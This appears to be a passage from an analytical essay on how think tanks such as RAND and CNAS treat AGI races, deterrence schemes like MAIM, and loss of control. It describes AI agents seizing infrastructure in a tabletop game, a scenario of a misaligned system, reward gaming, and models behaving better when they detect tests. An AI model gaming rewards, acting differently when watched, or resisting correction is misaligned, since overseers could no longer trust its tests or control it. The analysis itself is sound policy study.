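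The advice that went with the list gave the subject less attention. In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre recommended that officials learn the state of the technology, look for military uses (including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon"), and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. He did not recommend research on giving machines the right goals. The Washington Times (2025) began its report on the hearing with wonder weapons.

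According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that hurries to build a wonder weapon before its rival has less time to find out whether anyone can turn the machine off.

RAND has also studied the danger of losing control of AI separately. In the 61-page *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged governments and companies to protect models from theft and build stronger safety cultures.

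### Is speed or uncertainty the danger?

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and others. The editors had asked how competition for AGI might affect peace between countries.

Sarah Kreps thought a long period before AGI would be the most dangerous time, because governments could not tell how far their rivals had got and might act on a wrong guess. She argued that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage took nearly the opposite view. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and he thought companies in a hurry were already cutting corners on safety. Kreps's proposal works only if speed and openness go together, but a government that thinks it is close to winning has a strong incentive to be secretive.

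James Fearon doubted that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find every weapon at once, while the enemy could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from networks. The attacker could also never rehearse the attack. Parnas had made a similar point about missile defense in 1985. Fearon worried more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and turn societies against themselves. Karl Mueller of RAND replied, in effect, that beliefs matter as much as facts, because a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still strike.

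The part of the editors' introduction titled "The Problem of Control" is about deterring attacks and managing competition between states. Brundage's discussion of catastrophic accidents comes closest to the problem of controlling the machines themselves. Anyone asked about "international security and stability" would probably have written about states too. The commissioning question shaped the answers, as the printed questionnaire did in 1964.

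### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing the race also came from outside the defense budget. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI worked for the Pentagon. They defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Their plan to deter a rush to build it, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

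1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that it might even escape nuclear retaliation. If it lost control of the machines, everyone would be in danger.
2. Other governments could not rely on its promises, so they would see either outcome as a threat to their survival.
3. They could do something about it. Their agents could spoil a training run, and their missiles could destroy a data center.
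4. A government that expected such sabotage would have little to gain from a dash, and might accept limits and inspections instead.

They most wanted to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but they treated it as something rivals should prevent each other from starting. They also proposed that governments announce in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and develop ways to verify what a data center is doing.

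Loss of control is important to this argument. Cade had expected competition to make governments surrender control, but Hendrycks and his coauthors hoped that competitors' fear would prevent this, because each government would have to answer to rivals who did not want to share the consequences of its mistake.

MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction a country retaliates only if someone attacks it, whereas under MAIM it attacks first to stop a project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a September reply to critics, compared such an attack to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

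### Harder to watch than a missile silo

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and the silo is there the next day. Jason Ross Arnold argued that nobody can watch an AI project as reliably. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gave four reasons:

- Governments can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms, like those behind DeepSeek's R1, are invisible from outside.
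- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may contribute to it.
- The spying itself could provoke a crisis, because an agent who monitors a project can also steal from it.

A mistake in either direction would be dangerous. Arnold imagined Americans seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and responding with sabotage, and spies missing a new design until it was too late. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and others, described a similar problem for treaties. Nuclear facilities are distinctive, but military and civilian AI can run on the same machines, so inspectors would have to look into a country's secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggested a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware.

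Suppose a government would lose 100 units if it ignored a real dash for superintelligence, and 10 if it sabotaged a harmless project and had to deal with the consequences. It would expect to lose less by sabotaging a project whenever it thought the chance of a real dash was above 10/110, or about 9 percent. The more firmly officials believe that superintelligence means domination, the weaker the evidence they will act on. In the nuclear case, officers could doubt the moon echoes at Thule in 1960 partly because a country whose forces can survive an attack has time to check. A government that fears sudden and permanent defeat has much less time to check whether a rival's project is a real threat.

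Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their objection that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a country, because it would lose its program by stopping anyway, so it might as well try to continue. A strike may also only delay the program, because the scientists, their ideas and possibly copies of the model would remain. Wildeford also criticized the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney questioned whether a country only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage.

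Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the race creates the danger, not their scheme. They argued that governments will spy on and threaten each other's projects anyway, so it is better to make the threats predictable. They thought an intelligence recursion would take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They wrote that data centers for the most advanced models are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that companies could not harden them quickly without falling behind. They also argued that deterrence does not need an exact boundary, since nobody knows precisely which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response, yet nobody has tested it.

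Their answer about predictable threats is their best, but it does not fully remove Arnold's objection, because a state that makes a clear threat still has to know when to carry it out. In reply to RAND's objection, they added that a determined rival would face consequences beyond losing its program. It would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its hostility, after which other countries could consider "sober next steps". In that case the rival would be deterred by the fear of war, and sabotage would serve as a warning. They also advised against hardening projects so heavily that rivals take alarm. But a laboratory left open to foreign saboteurs is also easier to steal from, and a thief could release a dangerous model where nobody can reach it.

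### Riding out the other side's success

Other analysts at RAND wanted to make a rival's lead less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) drew openly on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, in which a force that could ride out an attack had no need to shoot first. They recommended that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. They did not propose to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also offered mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

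In the Oxford model of an AI race, teams take fewer risks when a rival's success would hurt them less. A country that could survive losing would therefore have less reason to skip safety precautions. But the other country would have to feel safer too, and it could see its rival's defenses against enemy AI as preparation for an attack.

Resilience against a rival's weapons does not protect against an AI system that its own operators cannot stop. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND that July, Jackson (2026) considered a wider set of dangers. He started from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody can foresee, however good the safety devices are. Jackson expected AI agents to make such accidents common. He also listed deliberate misuse, economic upheaval,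 and AI systems that intentionally cause harm, for example by disrupting infrastructure to gain more power.

He argued that the winner will be whoever has the most benefit left after subtracting the damage. For example, one country might get advanced AI two years before a more careful country, gain 100 units a year from it and lose 40 a year to accidents. If the careful country gains the same 100 a year but loses only 20, the two have the same total eight years after the first country began, and the careful one is ahead from then on.

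Jackson called it a missed opportunity that people who write about AI safety rarely present it as a competitive advantage. Officials who care mainly about beating China may well listen to that argument. But because it justifies safety by its competitive benefit, it gives them no reason to take precautions that hurt their competitive position more than they help it. The argument also applies to damage that a country can recover from. Jackson deliberately left human extinction at one extreme of his range and concentrated on the cases in between.

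### Who did it?

Since Kahn, RAND has used scenarios to make people decide what they would do next. In 2025 it ran one about machines out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour tabletop exercise, a discussion game in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. The format came from the "Day After" exercises that RAND developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials.

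In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, analysts trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

The summary lists seven issues that shaped the players' decisions. The first is who was responsible for the attack, including whether China was involved, and the last is what the AI intended. The exercise's design partly explains this order, because the players did not learn until the second half that the attackers were machines. The players also had a practical reason to ask who was responsible. They wanted to mobilize forces near Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's immediate help shutting down networks if an AI had escaped. They could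 not do both, so a team that assumed a human enemy would have damaged its best chance of containing the machines.

Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centers. Players also wanted to be able to turn off particular systems, but many doubted that the government could do this. Nobody had asked RAND's automation panel in 1964 who could overrule a machine, and in 2025 officials playing a RAND game found that they did not know how to overrule one.

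### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Unlike Kahn, they meant their scenario as a forecast, so they dated events by month and included numerical estimates.

In their story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027. By March OpenBrain has a system that programs better than any person, and by September it has one that does AI research better than any person. Employees then find signs that this system is working toward goals of its own. China is about two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

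The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps going and the machines eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read and solves the problem in time, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. Adversaries and capabilities are as prominent as in any Cold War study, but they matter here because they put pressure on a decision about a misaligned machine. The story treats the race as real and as a cause of the disaster.

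The scenario's main events are set in 2027, so nobody can score them yet. When it came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 they published a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than the scenario had. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had expected AI to solve 85 percent of the problems on a standard software-repair test by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75 percent.

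At 65 percent of the forecast pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. But that rate describes only 2025. Progress in 2026 was very fast, and that spring the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. An error of a year or two would still be small next to RAND's 1964 forecast of machine translation, which was more than thirty years too early, but it would matter a good deal to a government that had hurried because of the date.

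### Misalignment as a military problem

A year after Mitre gave misalignment one sentence in his testimony, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a whole paper on it, *Off Target* (2026), by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu. *Off Target* begins with an example of ordinary unreliability, the Patriot battery whose clock drifted in 1991. Engineers could trace that fault through the code, but neural networks have no such code to read because developers train them instead of writing out their rules.

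Withers and his coauthors distinguish misalignment from unreliability in three ways. Improving an unreliable system reduces its mistakes, but improving a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things only makes it better at hitting them. A misaligned system can also pass its tests if the wrong goal happens to produce the right behavior in them. And its errors tend to add up, because it works steadily toward the wrong goal and may resist correction.

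One way this can happen is specification gaming, when a system finds a trick that earns the reward. Researchers once trained a robot arm to grasp objects by having people judge its success through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

Another is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal. In the standard example, researchers trained a program to run through the levels of a video game and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. The program got there every time. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Both goals earned the same score on every training level, so more levels of that kind could not have distinguished them.

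Von Kármán's missile that homed in on gamma rays had a similar weakness, but its makers had picked the stand-in, whereas here the machine picks it and nobody knows until conditions change. In war, conditions change all the time, and the enemy tries to change them. The CNAS paper warns of systems that learn to win battles without regard to escalation. A program could learn this if fast victories always came with safe outcomes in its training games.

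Testing has also become harder, because some models can detect when they are being tested. On some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it suspected a test more than 80 percent of the time, while its predecessor did so less than 10 percent of the time. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. CNAS recommends eight remedies.

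| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hire specialists in alignment | Misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability, sometimes in surprising ways |
| Build realistic test environments | Models may behave better when they notice a test |
| Run exercises that assume the model is working against its operators | Safeguards should hold even if alignment fails |
| Fund basic research on alignment | Competing companies will probably invest too little |
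| Verify how developers trained a model, without exposing their secrets | Nobody may be able to remove a hidden fault afterward |
| Buy from at least two independent developers | One model's flaw could otherwise affect everything |
| Support outside evaluators | Developers have conflicts of interest |
| Keep technical experts on call | Government may suddenly need them |

Some of these are old military habits. The two-man rule for nuclear weapons also assumed that an insider might go wrong, and buying models from two developers extends that rule to machines. This safeguard fails if both models share a flaw, which is quite possible when companies train them in similar ways on similar text.

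Treating misalignment as a military problem makes it the responsibility of the Pentagon, which has the money to pay for test ranges and can refuse to buy a model. Withers and his coauthors give the Pentagon a reason to do both, since they expect trust to replace capability as the main limit on what armed forces can do with AI. They want DARPA and IARPA to fund research that Wiener and Good could not have persuaded anyone to pay for. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the paper, so here too a private donor helped bring the subject to the defense establishment.

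The framing also changes whose intentions count. For a commander, an aligned system does what the commander authorized, including deception, secrecy and the use of force. The paper gives "inappropriate whistleblowing attempts" as an example of misalignment, but most people would want to know what the model was reporting before they agreed. If the order was illegal, a system perfectly aligned in this sense is an instrument of misuse. The paper mentions that AI might collect intelligence illegally, but treats this as a failure of the machine. It also assumes that the armed forces will adopt these systems, so its eight remedies do not include the one Kahn and Parnas recommended, which was to leave a machine unbuilt.

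### The Cold War's standards of safety

Others think the armed forces already had better standards and are giving them up. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, go back to the work of Chauncey Starr. Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis, asked how much risk a society would accept in return for a technology's benefits. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, and a design target ten thousand times stricter. If all 340 million Americans faced those risks, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target about three.

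Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks and the public, through its institutions, should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over both jobs. They say these groups invoke a supposed race with China and speculative fears of extinction to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail the older standards. They call this "safety revisionism". Terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use, come to mean something looser. This could backfire, because unreliable and insecure systems would give China more to exploit.

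Their history supports part of this. Starr worked during a nuclear arms race and did not conclude that it excused lower standards. But they make the Cold War sound more democratic than it was. Until the mid-1970s the same federal agency promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the public had no say in how much risk of an accidental nuclear explosion the Air Force accepted.

It is also hard to apply Starr's numbers to a neural network. By the reasoning Iklé's group applied to bombs, testers would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and the trials would have to resemble real use. They do not if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly answer that a system whose risk nobody can estimate should not be in a weapon, which is close to what Parnas said about missile defense.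 Their case is weaker when they group people who fear extinction with people who want faster adoption. Some people hold both views, as Aschenbrenner did, but many who fear extinction want companies to slow down or stop.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which the CNAS paper quotes, is better evidence for them than anything they had in 2025. It sets a risk threshold because of the race, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." But defense officials, not technologists, set that threshold, and within weeks they were in open dispute with Anthropic.
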